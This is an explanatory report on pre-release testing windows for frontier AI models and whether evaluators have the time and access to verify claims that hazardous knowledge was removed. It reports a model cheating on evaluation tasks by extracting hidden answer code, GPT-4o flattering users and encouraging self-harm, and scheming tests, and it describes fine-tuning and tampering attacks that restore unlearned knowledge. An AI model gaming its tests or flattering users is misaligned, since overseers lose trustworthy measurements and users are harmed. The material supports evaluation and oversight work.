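# How long external evaluators get before an AI model is released, and whether it is enough to test knowledge removal

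## What has to be tested before release, and why time matters

Pre-release evaluation is the testing of an AI model before its developer releases it to the public. Developers do much of this testing themselves, and many also give access to external evaluators, such as research organisations, auditors and government institutes. Much of the testing concerns dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon. Some developers respond to this concern by saying they kept the dangerous knowledge out of the model or removed it afterwards.

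It is hard to check whether knowledge has been removed from a model, because a model that lacks the knowledge and one that merely fails to show it can give the same answers to every question on a test. To tell them apart, an evaluator has to retrain the model, attack it, and try something else when the attack fails. Evaluators often lack the time for this. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that evaluators still tend to get days rather than weeks.

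### Weights, checkpoints and two kinds of release

A language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a much shorter program that uses them to continue a text. Training sets the weights. In pretraining, the longest stage, the developer feeds the model an enormous body of text and adjusts the weights in small steps to make the model better at predicting what comes next. Models pick up most of their knowledge at this stage. Fine-tuning is further training on a much smaller set of examples. Developers use it to make a model follow instructions or decline certain requests, but anyone else who can change the weights can use it for other purposes. Developers periodically save the weights during training, and each saved version is called a checkpoint. The checkpoint that evaluators test may differ from the one released to the public.

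A served model stays on the developer's computers, and users reach it through an API (application programming interface), a channel for sending requests and receiving answers. The developer can filter what goes in and out, watch for misuse and close accounts. An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download, run and retrain. Anyone who downloads such a model can easily switch off any filter that came with it, and nobody can monitor its use from one place (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*). Because some developers offer fine-tuning through an API, and weights can leak, *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) treats retraining as a risk for some served models too.

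### Removal and suppression

One way to remove knowledge is to filter dangerous material out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this for material related to biological weapons, using models of 6.9 billion parameters that they trained from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They used a blocklist to flag documents that contained at least two suspicious terms. The stricter version of the filter removed every flagged document, about 8% of the pretraining data. The milder version used a small classifier during the last stretch of training to recheck flagged documents and restore harmless ones. The whole filtering pipeline used less than 1% as much computation as training.

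The other route is unlearning, which retrains a finished model to make it lose the knowledge. Some methods adjust the weights so that text on the forbidden subject becomes less probable while other text stays as probable as before. Another common method, RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), disturbs the model's internal activity whenever the subject comes up. Unlearning costs far less than training a new model, but the weights don't hold each fact in a separate place. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, stress that nobody can find and delete an item in a model as one deletes a row from a database. The survey *SoK* (2025) separates methods that aim at removal from those that aim only at suppression, and notes that full and irreversible erasure is hard to guarantee.

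For an evaluator, suppression means that the knowledge remains in the weights but the model does not normally show it. (Bogen and colleagues use the word more broadly, for anything that keeps content out of a model's output, including filters.) *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) defines removal exactly. For the question of whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949, unlearning has removed the answer, 1948, if the weights would have been the same, apart from chance variation, had the true answer been 1949. If Y is the answer, θ is the weights after the original training and U is the unlearning process, the condition is I(U(θ), Y) = 0, which means that the unlearned weights carry no information about the answer. Deeb and Roger estimate this quantity for real models, rather than calculating it, by attacking the model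 and checking what knowledge they can recover.

An attack is necessary because a model can fail questions while the answers are still in its weights. For example, two models might give the same wrong answers to a hundred questions. An evaluator then briefly trains each of them on text about the same subject that does not contain the answers. Afterwards, one model gets most of the questions right and the other still fails. The training cannot have taught the first model those answers, so they must already have been in its weights.

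Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, built something close to this pair. They trained one 100-million-parameter model on English and Korean, and another on English alone. Then they trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only model until their outputs matched almost perfectly, on Korean text as well as English. When both were then trained on Korean for 500 steps, the formerly bilingual model regained the language much faster than the English-only model learned it. A third model, trained from random weights to imitate the same outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only one. These models are tiny, and Korean is not a hazard. But the outputs matched so closely that asking more questions, or cleverer ones, would have revealed very little.

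Unlearning usually seems to suppress knowledge rather than remove it, though not always. In *Measure, Don't Optimize*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined 398 publicly available unlearned models that were supposed to have forgotten a set of fictitious authors. They looked for the authors' names in the models' intermediate computations, in cases where the models did not give those names in their answers, and compared the results with a control model that had never seen the authors. The names were more accessible than in the control in 85% of the unlearned models, and the difference was statistically significant in 73%. One method, NPO, did much better, with a typical score at the control's level. These figures may somewhat understate the problem, because the models had learned about the authors in fine-tuning, and Deeb and Roger's results suggest that unlearning can look more robust when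 tested on such facts than it is on knowledge from pretraining.

Filtering avoids this problem, because knowledge the model never learned cannot remain hidden in it. But Bogen and colleagues note that models generalise beyond their training data, so leaving documents out does not guarantee what a model can or cannot produce. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone put it in the prompt. Filtered models can also learn the missing knowledge later. *DETER* (2026), which used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in, found that the largest filtered model (about a billion parameters) needed only about 100,000 tokens of medical text, roughly the length of a novel, to catch up with an unfiltered one. For a model that people can retrain, the useful question is therefore how much effort it takes to restore the missing knowledge.

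### Relearning tests, tampering and adaptive attacks

A relearning test measures how much additional training data and computation it takes to bring the removed knowledge back. Deeb and Roger observe that this measurement means little by itself, because some of the gain may be new learning. Song and colleagues therefore give the same training to a control model that never saw the material and subtract its gain. Deeb and Roger instead train the model on some of the facts and test it only on the rest, choosing facts that can't be inferred from one another. Results also vary with the training settings, so Lee and colleagues repeat the test at several settings and count the worst outcome. In practice, one relearning test requires multiple training runs and a fair comparison. For a large commercial model, the comparison may be the hardest part to get, since training a control from scratch is often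 prohibitively expensive.

Tampering is the wider category, which covers any change to a model's weights or internal activations that weakens its safeguards. Researchers have studied fine-tuning most, but cutting out part of the weights, storing them at lower precision, merging two models and altering activations while the model runs can all have the same effect. People can do any of these without meaning harm. O'Brien and colleagues compared their filtered models with models protected by circuit breaking, a method that scrambles the internal processing of dangerous text. The two did about equally well on ordinary questions. After fine-tuning on general text unrelated to biology, circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models showed no more knowledge of biology than before.

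An adaptive attack is one that an evaluator designs against a particular defence and revises after each failure. Such attacks are needed because defences have often done worse when tested by people other than their inventors. Casper and colleagues report that papers on training-based defences often claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of examples of hostile fine-tuning, but that the best have withstood only several hundred steps when other teams attacked them. One step usually uses several examples, so the gap is smaller than it looks, but it has recurred even with methods designed to resist tampering. Fixed tests can also become misleading when models are trained to pass them. When Song and colleagues trained models to score well on their own internal audit, the scores improved but the hidden knowledge became easier to recover.

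### What access each test needs

Charnock and colleagues distinguish three depths of access to a model. For knowledge removal they work out as follows.

| Access | What the evaluator can do | What this can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Put questions to the model and read the answers, sometimes with its written reasoning, with filters off, or on several checkpoints | That knowledge is present, if an answer reveals it |
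| Grey-box | Also fine-tune on the evaluator's own data, and see the probabilities behind each word and some internal activations | How much training brings the knowledge back |
| White-box | Also change activations, use gradients (the signals that guide training) and define what fine-tuning optimises | How the model stands up to a wide range of tampering, and what traces remain inside it |

A correct and detailed answer proves that a model has the knowledge, but a series of wrong answers gives only what Che and colleagues describe as a lower bound on what the model can do. In *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026), several common unlearning methods suppressed only the phrasings used in the unlearning, and a check with reworded questions rejected 77–87% of the models they produced. Multiple-choice tests can also overstate what a model knows. O'Brien and colleagues found that always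 picking the longest answer scored 46% on a standard four-option test of biothreat-related knowledge, compared with 25% for random guessing.

A relearning test needs at least grey-box access. The access an adaptive attack needs depends on the defence. Sending questions may be enough to attack a model that has only learned to refuse, but it can't show whether a safeguard in the weights survives retraining. Everyone who downloads an open-weight model has white-box access from the first day, so an evaluator who could only send it questions before release has tested it with less access than those users will have. Developers have reasons to limit evaluators' access, chiefly that deeper access can expose trade secrets such as a model's architecture. That reason is much weaker when the developer is about to publish the weights.

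Giving evaluators more access does not necessarily make up for giving them less time. Charnock and colleagues note that evaluators who can see a model's word probabilities need fewer samples to reach a firm result, but that evaluators typically need more time to make use of each additional form of access.

### Access window, working time and the point of no return

The access window is the calendar time between an evaluator's first access to a model and the model's release. Working time is the part of that window the evaluator can spend testing. If access opens on a Monday and the model is released on the Friday of the following week, the window is eleven days. Subtracting the weekend, two days when the fine-tuning interface is down, and one day for writing up leaves six days of working time. Training runs can continue over the weekend, but someone has to read the results and decide what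 to try next.

The developer's own testing can begin with early checkpoints, long before any outsider sees the model, so a launch announcement can cite "months of safety testing" when external evaluators had only a week of access. According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators who have three weeks or less usually cannot design new methods, adapt existing ones or re-run tests that failed, and these steps make up most of an adaptive attack. A longer window also carries a risk, because the developer may keep changing the model until the evaluators' checkpoint is too different from the released one.

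A problem found after release is more serious if the developer can no longer fix it. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model that it served itself. After the release, outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the earlier one. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from the same company, which had over 3 million downloads a month when they wrote. Even if OpenAI stopped distributing that model or published a better one, the copies on other people's machines would keep working.

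With a served model, the developer can also add a filter or restrict accounts while it repairs the weights. With an open-weight model, only protections in the weights have a chance of lasting, and the developer has to get them right before publication. Casper and colleagues warn that a fault in the data filtering may be discovered only at the end of a long training run and may require training the model again from the start. If an evaluator discovers just before launch that brief retraining restores the removed knowledge, the developer has to choose between a long delay and publishing a model with a known fault.

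Publishing a model's weights brings in many more testers than any developer could invite, which Casper and colleagues count among the benefits of open weights. Developers can use what those testers find to improve the next model, but they cannot recall the one already released. Even so, most of the technical reports for frontier open-weight models that Casper and colleagues examined included no tampering tests.

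## How long evaluators have had

Developers usually publish a system card when they release a model, describing the tests and their results. Some cards also give the date an external evaluator got access, or the number of days the evaluator worked. These evaluators include METR, a research non-profit that measures what models can do on their own; Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour; SecureBio, which tests models on biology; and two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

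Some dates in the table below come from OpenAI's *o1 system card*, its *GPT-4.5 system card*, its system card for o3 and o4-mini, and METR's (2026) report on GPT-5.6 Sol. The six months for GPT-4 come from a Financial Times report summarised in The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, and the two rows for September 2026 come from ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Most other rows rest on miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a list of quotations from system cards and evaluators' reports. miclchen compiled the list with an AI model and only spot-checked it, so anyone who wants to use one of those rows as a precedent should check the original first. Business days are the weekdays between the stated dates, excluding public holidays and the day of release.

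| Model | Evaluator | First access | Release | Working time | Type of access | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Outside experts | Recruitment from August 2022 | March 2023 | About six months of testing, as reported | Hands-on probing | The Decoder; miclchen |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Unnamed groups | No date | February 2024 | "A number of weeks" | Black-box, through an API | miclchen |
| GPT-4o | Red teamers | Early March 2024 | 13 May 2024 | About 2.5 months before release | Successive snapshots | miclchen |
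| o1-mini | METR | 28 August 2024 | 12 September 2024 | 8 business days | API | OpenAI, o1 card |
| o1-preview | METR | 3 September 2024 (an early version on 26 August) | 12 September 2024 | 5 business days | API | OpenAI, o1 card |
| GPT-4.5 | METR | No date | February 2025 | 7 days, at most 5 of them business days | Earlier checkpoint, some of OpenAI's results | OpenAI, GPT-4.5 card |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | METR | No date | February 2025 | Mostly one week, possibly after release | No details | miclchen |
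| o3 and o4-mini | METR | No date | April 2025 | 15 days or "three weeks" | Earlier checkpoints, some of OpenAI's results | OpenAI, o3 card; miclchen |
| GPT-5 | METR | 10 July 2025 | 7 August 2025 | Three weeks, in a window of 20 business days | Checkpoints | miclchen |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | UK AISI | 22 September 2025 | 29 September 2025 | Under a week, at most 5 business days | Early snapshot | miclchen; Charnock and colleagues |
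| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | METR | 4 November 2025 | November 2025 | Two weeks; 8 business days to first findings | Checkpoint | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | UK AISI | 13 November 2025 | 24 November 2025 | 8 days, 6 of them business days | No details | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | CAISI | No date | 24 November 2025 | One week, with at least 2–3 days of attacks | No details | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | UK AISI | No date | 5 February 2026 | 3 working days | No details | miclchen |
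| GPT-5.5 | SecureBio | 2 April 2026 | April 2026 | 8 days, 6 of them business days | Two checkpoints | miclchen |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | METR | No date | June 2026 | No length | API: final checkpoint, "railfree" version, raw reasoning | METR |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | UK AISI | None before release | 1 September 2026 | None | None | ITPro |
| GPT-6 Astra | UK AISI | Before release, no date | September 2026 | No length | No details | ITPro |

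Since the autumn of 2024, the evaluators whose working time is known have mostly had between a few days and three weeks. The shortest period in the table is UK AISI's three working days on Claude Opus 4.6. The longest dated window since then is METR's, which had 20 business days between its first access to GPT-5 and the release and worked for about three weeks of that time. This window only just reaches the length recommended in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, under which, as miclchen quotes it, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluation methods. The table covers only some of the models released since June 2026, and a model's absence from it is not evidence of whether or how it was tested.

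### Weights, fine-tuning and an untested filter

There is no record, for any row in the table, of an evaluator who had the model's weights, could fine-tune it, or tested a claim of knowledge removal. Where the sources describe the evaluators' access, it was black-box, sometimes with safeguards switched off or the model's written reasoning visible. That access is not enough for a relearning test, however long the evaluators have.

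OpenAI made a claim of this kind for GPT-4.5. Its system card says that one safeguard was filtering "a highly targeted set of CBRN proliferation data" (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) out of the pretraining data. METR spent its seven days on quick experiments with autonomous tasks and AI research tasks, and Apollo tested whether the model would scheme against its developers. Neither kind of test measures what the model knows about the filtered material.

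OpenAI's own results for GPT-4.5 don't show what the filter achieved either. On a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology, the model scored 83% before safety measures and 85% after, about the same as its predecessors. On long written questions about the five stages of making a biological threat, the version without safety measures scored between 0% and 59%, depending on the stage. The version with them scored 0% on every stage because it refused to answer, which an evaluator who saw only the finished model could easily mistake for missing knowledge. The scores don't show that the filter failed, since OpenAI aimed it at a narrow set of documents with little or no legitimate use and the questions cover a wider range of material. Measuring the filter's effect would have required a relearning test or a comparison with an unfiltered model.

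Even for its open-weight model gpt-oss, OpenAI asked outsiders to review its fine-tuning experiments rather than repeat them, according to *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (OpenAI, 2025).

### Undisclosed windows and figures that don't match

miclchen includes only models with a stated or approximate access period, and warns that many others had external testing of unknown length. The typical window could therefore be longer or shorter than the table suggests. Sometimes a single card gives one evaluator's time and omits another's. OpenAI's card for o3 and o4-mini puts METR's work at 15 days but gives no length for the US and UK government institutes, although those two tested biological capabilities and METR did not.

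An evaluator who thinks a testing window was too short may need the developer's permission to say how short it was. Under the contract excerpts that OpenAI published in November 2025, the terms of the agreement are confidential, and evaluators need written approval before they publish findings about an unreleased model. METR notes that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about GPT-5.6 Sol that depended on non-public information. METR also says that it understood OpenAI's review as a check for trade secrets and changed none of its conclusions afterward.

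Published figures can also disagree. OpenAI gives 15 days for METR's work on o3, while METR's report gives three weeks. OpenAI may have counted only business days, since three weeks contain 15 of them, but this is a guess. If OpenAI meant calendar days, METR had only ten or eleven business days, and someone who cites o3 as a precedent could get the length of the evaluation wrong by about a third.

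METR did most of its work on Claude 3.7 Sonnet in a single week, but that week may have come after Anthropic released the model in February 2025. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, also by METR, dates the report on that work to 4 April. If the work was done after the release, the week has no bearing on pre-release access. For GPT-4o, the red-teaming ran from early March to late June 2024, but the model came out on 13 May, so about six weeks of the testing period fell after the release.

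### Testing one checkpoint and releasing another

Evaluators often test a version of the model that the public never gets. METR spent its week with GPT-4.5 testing an earlier checkpoint. For o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI gave outside assessors both early checkpoints and the final candidates, but according to the system card, METR tested the earlier ones. When US AISI and UK AISI (2024) published their joint tests of o1 in December 2024, they warned that an updated version might give different findings.

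The difference between a near-final model and the released one can be large. OpenAI tested a near-final version of o1-preview and the final version on the same hacking challenges, with twelve attempts at each. The near-final version solved 26.7% of the high-school-level challenges, and the final version solved 43.0%. At professional level the figure rose from 2.5% to 7.3%, while neither version solved any of the college-level challenges. OpenAI judged that even the higher scores stayed below its threshold for medium risk, but an evaluator with access only to the near-final version would have reported a noticeably weaker model than the one released. OpenAI released o1-preview nine days after METR got access to it.

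Developers sometimes argue that a late change is too small to matter. OpenAI's *o3-mini system card* describes small incremental improvements after a near-final checkpoint and treats the red-teaming conclusions as still valid for the released model. That may be reasonable for ordinary capabilities, but knowledge removal calls for more caution because a developer can apply unlearning late in development. A relearning test on a checkpoint from before the unlearning would test the wrong model, and a test on a checkpoint from after it could still miss the effect of later training. METR had the final checkpoint when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol in 2026, so that evaluation avoided this problem.

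### Days of access and days of work

Evaluators test for only part of any window. CAISI had a one-week window for Claude Opus 4.5 and spent at least two or three days of it attacking the model. METR's work on o1-preview stopped on 9 September 2024, three days before the release, and slow API responses made some of its comparisons imprecise. Apollo received two checkpoints of Claude Opus 4.6, on 24 and 26 January 2026, and the model was released on 5 February. According to miclchen, Apollo has indicated that it had less time to test than those dates suggest, and it gave no formal assessment of the model.

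The tests themselves have become longer as models have improved. In December 2026, UK AISI reported results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network that two OpenAI models had to break into without help. A typical run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and GPT-6 Astra 42.6 hours, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). An evaluator with three days could not finish two such runs of GPT-6 Astra one after the other. Running several at once helps if the developer's usage limits allow it, but not when the evaluator needs one result to plan the next attempt.

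UK AISI's Zero Energy test took far longer to build than to run. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that UK AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it. Evaluators can do this work before they get access to a model, as long as the test doesn't depend on that particular model. Even after this preparation, UK AISI found a network configuration error that gave the models an easier starting position than intended. An evaluator with only a few days of access may not have time to correct such an error and run the test again.

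Interpreting the results also takes time. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated on its tasks, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR normally summarises a model's ability as the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. This estimate was about 11 hours when cheating attempts counted as failures and more than 270 hours when they counted as successes. METR considered none of its estimates robust. More days of model access would not necessarily have fixed this, because the problem lay partly in the tasks, but someone had to find the cheating to know that the headline figure was unreliable.

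METR had five business days to test o1-preview and eight to test o1-mini, and said this was too short to confidently put an upper limit on what the models could do. A small amount of work on the agent scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools and act in steps, had raised their performance substantially. Many of the remaining failures looked fixable, and METR expected a little fine-tuning to raise performance further. The failures were therefore partly due to METR's lack of time to fix them.

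### The Financial Times report of April 2025

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from six months for GPT-4 to only days for o3. People involved said the newer tests were less thorough and short of resources. According to The Decoder's summary, sources attributed the hurry to competition with companies such as Meta, Google and xAI.

The fall is probably real, but the two figures measure different things. Six months is the length of the whole testing effort for GPT-4. The model's system card, as miclchen quotes it, states when OpenAI began recruiting experts but not how long any of them had the model. METR worked on o3 for two to three weeks, longer than "days" suggests, although other testers may have had less. Even so, TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time* quotes METR as saying that it did the evaluation "in a relatively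 short time" and tried only simple agent scaffolds, and that it expected more effort to produce higher scores.

The report contained two other criticisms that matter more for knowledge removal, one of them about fine-tuning. OpenAI had committed to testing how far people could adapt its models for misuse, such as developing biological weapons. This testing requires special datasets, fine-tuning and outside experts. According to the Financial Times, OpenAI had done it only for older, less capable models. OpenAI replied that there was no agreed requirement for such procedures, and that it followed best practice and documented its methods openly.

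OpenAI's card for o3 and o4-mini gives some support to that reply, since it mentions custom training as one of the company's own test methods. Its example is a "helpful-only" model, which OpenAI trains to answer every request, even a harmful one. Removing refusals this way helps show what a model already knows, but is no substitute for a relearning test.

The other criticism came from a former technical employee, who called it bad practice to test checkpoints instead of the released model. OpenAI said the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models, but its own scores for o1-preview show that this has not always been true. Johannes Heidecke, who led OpenAI's safety systems, also defended the shorter schedule, saying the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI said automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient. Automation saves time on fixed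 sets of questions, but less on an adaptive attack.

### What the companies said about their longest window

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, has asked developers in two surveys for the longest continuous access that any external evaluator had before release. In the published answers to the earlier survey, OpenAI chose "more than two weeks" and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI chose "more than three weeks". xAI said it had commissioned no external testing before release.

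Some companies reported longer periods in the later survey. The Future of Life Institute records more than two and at most three weeks for OpenAI's GPT-5, more than three and at most five for Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and more than five for xAI's Grok-4. The companies reported these figures themselves, and neither Google DeepMind nor xAI named its evaluators, so outsiders can't ask those evaluators to confirm them. Each figure is also the longest time any evaluator had, so a company's other evaluators may have had much less.

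OpenAI's answer that evaluators had at most three weeks of continuous access seems to conflict with the table, which shows that METR first got access to GPT-5 four weeks before the release. Perhaps METR's access was interrupted or ended before the release, or OpenAI counted only the time METR spent testing. METR shared its preliminary results on 1 August, about three weeks after it began, which fits either explanation. Either way, METR had less usable time than the 20 business days between first access and release.

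The surveys are more informative about the depth of access. The earlier questionnaire listed "fine-tuning interface without safety gatekeeping" and direct access to weights or activations as possible answers, and no company chose either. In the later survey, OpenAI, xAI and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) reported that the deepest access they had given was to a helpful-only or base model, and Google DeepMind reported black-box access with the safety filters off.

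Even less information is available for several developers of open-weight models. The later survey's entry on external evaluators for Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1 is "Not Mentioned". Z.ai reported that an academy under China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology tested its open-weight GLM-4.6 for what the company called general safety issues, but the survey's entry does not give the length of the testing.

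### Who got access in 2026

In 2026, the question for some evaluators became whether they would get a model before release at all. In May, CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models for national security risks before release. It already had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reports that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, and that developers also supplied versions with weaker safeguards. The agreements allow tests in classified settings. The article gives no minimum testing period, so it is unclear how long CAISI gets with each model.

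UK AISI relies on developers to share models voluntarily, and they do not always do so. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September without first giving it to UK AISI, although the Financial Times reported that comparable US organisations had received it. ITPro describes this as the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release testing. A UK government spokesperson pointed out that the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release the week before.

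On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from UK AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and a senior US official said the government wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Anthropic had said in its announcement of Mythos 5.1 that only a set of US organisations could use the model and that it was working with the government to widen access.

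A rule that the American government tests first leaves the British less time to test before launch, even if they eventually get the model, unless the developer postpones the launch. The two could test in parallel, but the request ruled that out. It would also be hard for outsiders to tell how long the first stage was meant to last, because the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but had not published it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared in September.

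On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed the request, so American developers could again share models with UK AISI before release. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) repeated the report and noted that representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic had not immediately responded to requests for comment. That month Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that the institute was evaluating the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but he didn't list all of them or say when access had begun. According to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, he was confident that the institute would be able to test the newest generation, but said that a country relying on others' technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

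In the United States, CAISI, the body with the broadest agreements, was by then publishing less. The government had renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and it had no permanent head and had stopped releasing its research, the Associated Press reported in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Its budget of $10 million a year was about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Two former officials said that the White House had asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office. As long as CAISI publishes no reports, outsiders must rely on the developers to learn how long it had with each model and what it tested.

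## How long a relearning test takes

There is no record that the evaluators in the previous section ran a relearning test, so their access windows are a poor guide to how long one takes. Studies in which researchers had the model's weights are a better guide. In those studies, a training run took less than a day, and much of the remaining work went into making sure that a higher score meant the model had recovered knowledge.

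### Choosing the questions and the training text

An evaluator has to choose how to measure the knowledge before training begins, because a poor measure spoils every later comparison. O'Brien and colleagues started with 1,273 four-option questions on biology related to biological threats. They showed three other language models the answer options without the questions, and the models still chose correctly 50–55% of the time, about twice the rate of guessing. The researchers then dropped the 405 questions that all three models got right. Their unfiltered model scored 53% on the full set but 43% on the remaining 868 questions. They also made a second version that hides the options, so a model has to rate each answer separately instead of comparing them.

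On the 868 questions left after removing those that were easy to guess, the strictly filtered model scored about 35%, eight points below the unfiltered one. With the answer options hidden, the filtered model scored 24%, no better than guessing, and the unfiltered model scored 36%. A score is uncertain by about three points either way with 868 questions and about ten with 100, so a short test could easily miss a difference of this size.

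Filtering might also have lowered the scores by removing practice with multiple-choice questions. To check this, O'Brien and colleagues trained a filtered and an unfiltered model on nearly 99,000 harmless multiple-choice documents. Both gained about two points, so the gap between them stayed the same.

The evaluator then chooses the text for the further training. Text on the removed subject resembles what a determined user would try, but it may contain the test answers. To test on held-out facts, Deeb and Roger divided their questions into five groups of 157, trained on four and tested on the fifth. For a set of invented birthdays, they checked that the facts were independent by training a model that had never seen any of them. After training on four groups, it scored at most 31% on the fifth, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

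Independent facts are hard to find for some subjects, and the method does not suit skills such as programming, where learning one part helps with the rest. In these cases, an evaluator may have to use ordinary text on the subject and a control model to tell how much of the gain is new learning. Evaluators can do most of this preparation without the model under test.

### Training, measuring and comparing

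One training run is rarely enough, because the outcome depends on how the run is set up. O'Brien and colleagues made four runs on each model, using two kinds of fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger made twelve runs on each unlearned model, combining six training settings with two choices of test group.

The evaluator measures accuracy at intervals during each run, because it can recover early and then fall. Deeb and Roger tested after each of six passes through the training questions and kept the best score. Testing unrelated abilities also helps, since a low score may only mean that the model is damaged. In the comparison by Che and colleagues, the TAR method resisted tampering far better than the others, but its models often had trouble writing fluent text.

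The same training then has to be given to a model for comparison. A control that never had the knowledge shows how quickly a model can learn the subject from scratch, and the original model, from before the removal, shows what full recovery would look like. Deeb and Roger use the original model and report a ratio:

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining ÷ accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

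Both accuracies are for the held-out questions. The recovery rate can mislead because a model can get some questions right by guessing. If the original model scores 60% on four-option questions, a model that knows nothing will score about 25% and have a recovery rate of 42%, so the evaluator should report both accuracies alongside the recovery rate.

The full result is a plot of accuracy against training steps or tokens, with one curve for each model. Suppose the tested model starts at 26%, reaches 50% after 100 steps and 58% after 1,000. A control that never had the knowledge also starts at 26%, but reaches 29% and then 41%. The 21-point gap at 100 steps is strong evidence that the knowledge was still in the tested model's weights. By 1,000 steps the control has gained 15 points by learning from the training text, so an evaluator who reported only the tested model's final score would mistake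 some new learning for recovered knowledge.

Steps alone are hard to compare between studies, because a step can contain any amount of text. In the longest runs by O'Brien and colleagues, each step covered about 30,000 tokens. Casper and colleagues list tokens, steps, compute and effort as possible measures of an attack, and count this variety among the problems that existing evaluation tools have not solved. A result is much easier to use when the study reports both steps and tokens.

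### What relearning tests have found

Casper and colleagues report that further training has consistently undone the effects of the leading fine-tuning and unlearning methods within dozens of steps, though the best defences have lasted several hundred steps.

Che and colleagues tested 65 unlearned versions of an 8-billion-parameter model. They made 64 of these using eight methods, and another team had published the other one. The original model scored 70% on questions about hazardous biology. The best version from each method scored between 24% and 32%, but after the most effective of six kinds of tampering, seven of the eight scored between 57% and 71%. The eighth, TAR, scored 36%. Fine-tuning was especially effective, undoing the leading methods within 16 steps. The researchers did not test a control model that had never learned the biology, so some of the gain could be new learning, although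 16 steps allow little of it.

Deeb and Roger addressed that objection by testing only on held-out facts. For facts that an 8-billion-parameter model had learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% for all three unlearning methods they compared. Retraining still brought back most of the forgotten facts when they applied one method so aggressively that accuracy on material the model was supposed to keep fell to 25%. A method designed to make fine-tuning harder also failed once they searched more widely for training settings that worked.

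Filtered models have resisted relearning for much longer. O'Brien and colleagues trained theirs for up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of text about the filtered subject. Of the ten earlier studies they list for comparison, none went beyond 3,000 steps and six stopped at 500 or fewer. The filtered models were more resistant than the alternatives to every attack but one.

That one exception was an attack that altered the model's internal activations while it answered. It worked surprisingly well on multiple-choice questions but not when the options were hidden, so O'Brien and colleagues suspect it led the model to exploit the answer format. Adding circuit breaking initially stopped the filtered models from using dangerous information supplied in the prompt, but no model they tested, with or without circuit breaking, withstood fine-tuning combined with a supplied passage.

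Other filtered models may not be as resistant as O'Brien's, which had 6.9 billion parameters and were much less capable than the best open models of their size. The largest filtered model in *DETER* caught up with an unfiltered one after training on about a three-thousandth as much text as O'Brien's longest run used. The two results don't contradict each other, because the subjects and measures differ, but they show why an evaluator can't use a figure from another model.

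O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not very many. Anyone able to run 100 steps can run thousands more at little extra cost. They think collecting good training text may be the greater obstacle, but say the link between the effort of collecting it and the attack's success is poorly understood.

### Turning tokens into hours

The computation for a training run is roughly:

compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

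Processing a token takes about two operations per active parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more. Active parameters are the weights a model uses for a given token, which in many large models are only some of the total.

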